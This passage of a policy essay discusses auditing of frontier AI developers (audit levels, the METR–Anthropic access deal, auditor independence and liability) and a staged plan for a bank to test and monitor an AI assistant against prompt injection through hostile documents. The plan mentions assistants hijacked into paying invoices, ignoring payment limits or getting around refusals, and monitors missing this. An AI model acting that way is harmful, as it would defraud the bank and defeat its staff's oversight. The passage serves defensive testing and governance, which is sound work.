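- **Level 2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole.
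- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is, so a developer could do badly in a Level 2 audit. A buyer who saw only "Level 2" on a supplier's website could easily mistake the label for a judgement that the product is safe, as officials did with FedRAMP authorisations. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and would benefit if more companies bought audits.

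The most immediate commitments come from the White House accord of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

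These controls are directly relevant to the break-ins of 2026. They are meant partly to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A bank deciding in January whether to lift a restriction might know that its supplier had hired an auditor but have no findings to read.

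Political independence could also be a problem. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the dates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, so it matters whether the task force has any say over who the auditors are or what they conclude.

The UK government's plan for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, focuses on assessors. It proposes a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need, and includes an £11 million innovation fund. The plan could help buyers identify competent assessors, but it does not require developers to hire them.

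China's plans are closer to a product test. While restricting OpenClaw, the country planned trials of trustworthy agents that were to start in late March 2026, according to Particle.news' *China Curbs OpenClaw on Government Systems as Regulators Publish Security Guidance*. Some institutions required approval before use instead of banning the agent, and they could make passing such a trial a condition of approval. The value of a pass would depend on whether the trials included adaptive attacks and what failure rate they allowed.

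### Independence, access, competence and liability

An audit helps buyers only if they have reason to believe the auditor. In October 2026, Anthropic began the most ambitious arrangement so far, giving staff at METR access similar to that of its own employees. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

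METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

The terms Anthropic announced a month later answer some of this criticism. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), it can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture,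 but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms address payment and censorship but not friendships, and they don't give METR lasting authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners when it dislikes their findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that would help with any auditor, including published financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

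METR's access is better than before. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, since it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

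Giving evaluators deep access creates a security risk, because an intruder could steal their credentials instead of attacking the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the audited company's premises.

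Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, so Solaiman had a stake in how people judge evaluators, but the point is a good one, because access is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

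A bank needs another kind of expertise. A specialist in deceptive models might not recognise a supplier's changed account number as a common sign of fraud, while the bank's own fraud team would check it first. The bank could ask its fraud team to write the scenarios and outside testers to write the attacks.

Liability is harder to get right. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 for a report and faces a 3% chance of paying $10 million because it missed a flaw. Its expected loss of $300,000 is larger than its fee, so it would refuse the work. If the law protected it completely, it would have less reason to look carefully. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice, and an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation. This seems a sensible compromise once good practice exists, but auditors of frontier AI are still working out what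 it is.

### Lifting a bank's restriction in steps

An institution can relax a restriction before a mature auditing profession exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends introducing systems in stages, collecting data on them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. A bank could introduce an assistant that reads documents from outside the bank in the same way.

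Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's assistant meets the 120 attacks a year from the earlier example, and the bank will accept an average loss of $6,000 a year from attacks at each step. It can then work out how much testing each step needs:

- **Reading.** The assistant summarises documents but can't send messages, open links or load images. If a misleading summary costs $5,000 on average, the bank can tolerate 1.2 successful attacks a year. That is a failure rate of 1%, which takes 300 clean trials.
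- **Filing.** The assistant also sorts documents into case folders and sets reminders. If a hidden or misfiled document costs $50,000 because nobody sees it in time, the bank can tolerate only 0.12 successful attacks a year, which takes 3,000 clean trials.
- **Paying.** The assistant also pays small invoices. If a hijacked assistant could send out $500,000, the bank would need 30,000 clean trials. If the payment system stops it at $5,000 a day and staff check every payment daily, 300 would be enough.

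A limit on payments can therefore replace a lot of testing. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because the same attack could make the assistant ignore an instruction not to exceed $5,000. The bank might still run 3,000 trials before allowing payments, since attackers will try harder when there is money to steal. With that many trials, the expected loss would stay within $6,000 even if hostile documents became ten times as common.

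| | Reading | Filing | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test before approval** | 300 attacks by testers who can revise them, hidden among copies of old documents | 3,000 such attacks, and 300 tasks that the assistant can't finish within its permissions | 3,000 attacks using invoices, 300 tasks beyond its permissions, and a month in which staff approve every payment |
| **Threshold** | No summary follows a hidden instruction | No attack succeeds, and the assistant stops and asks in all 300 tasks | As for filing, and staff find no payment they would have refused |
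| **Monitoring signal** | Results from 100 harmless attacks planted in live work each month | Planted attacks, and the file system's log of refused requests | Planted invoices, and a daily check of payments by staff who don't use the assistant |
| **Ground for withdrawal** | Two planted attacks succeed in a month | As for reading, or the assistant tries to get around a refusal | Any payment that results from a hidden instruction, or any attempt to get around a limit |

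Withdrawal here means going back a step, or back to a ban if the assistant fails at reading. The bank needs a rule that responds to real problems without constant false alarms, such as withdrawing when at least two planted attacks succeed in the same month. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, that would happen only about once in 18 years. If the rate had risen to 5%, it would happen within a month 96% of the time.

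The filing and paying steps rely partly on logs and payment checks because these work even if a second AI system would miss what the assistant was doing. Testers should run the first trials on an isolated network.

If the supplier changed the model, the assistant would be limited to reading again until the new model passed the later tests, unless the supplier kept the old model available in the meantime. If each attack takes a tester 20 minutes, 3,000 attacks take 1,000 hours. A small bank could share this work with others that use the same product for similar documents, as long as each also ran some tests with its own files and permissions.

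The monitoring would cover only the approved assistant. If employees paste documents into private AI accounts, the bank may have no record to investigate after an incident. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identified this loss of oversight at Australian infrastructure operators. Starting with a useful read-only tool should reduce the use of private accounts.

Planted attacks can't measure what share of documents is hostile, but the bank can count the real attacks that its filters and staff find. If they find 100 in a month when the bank had assumed ten, expected losses rise at least tenfold. The bank should then go back a step until it has run more trials or reduced the loss from a failure.
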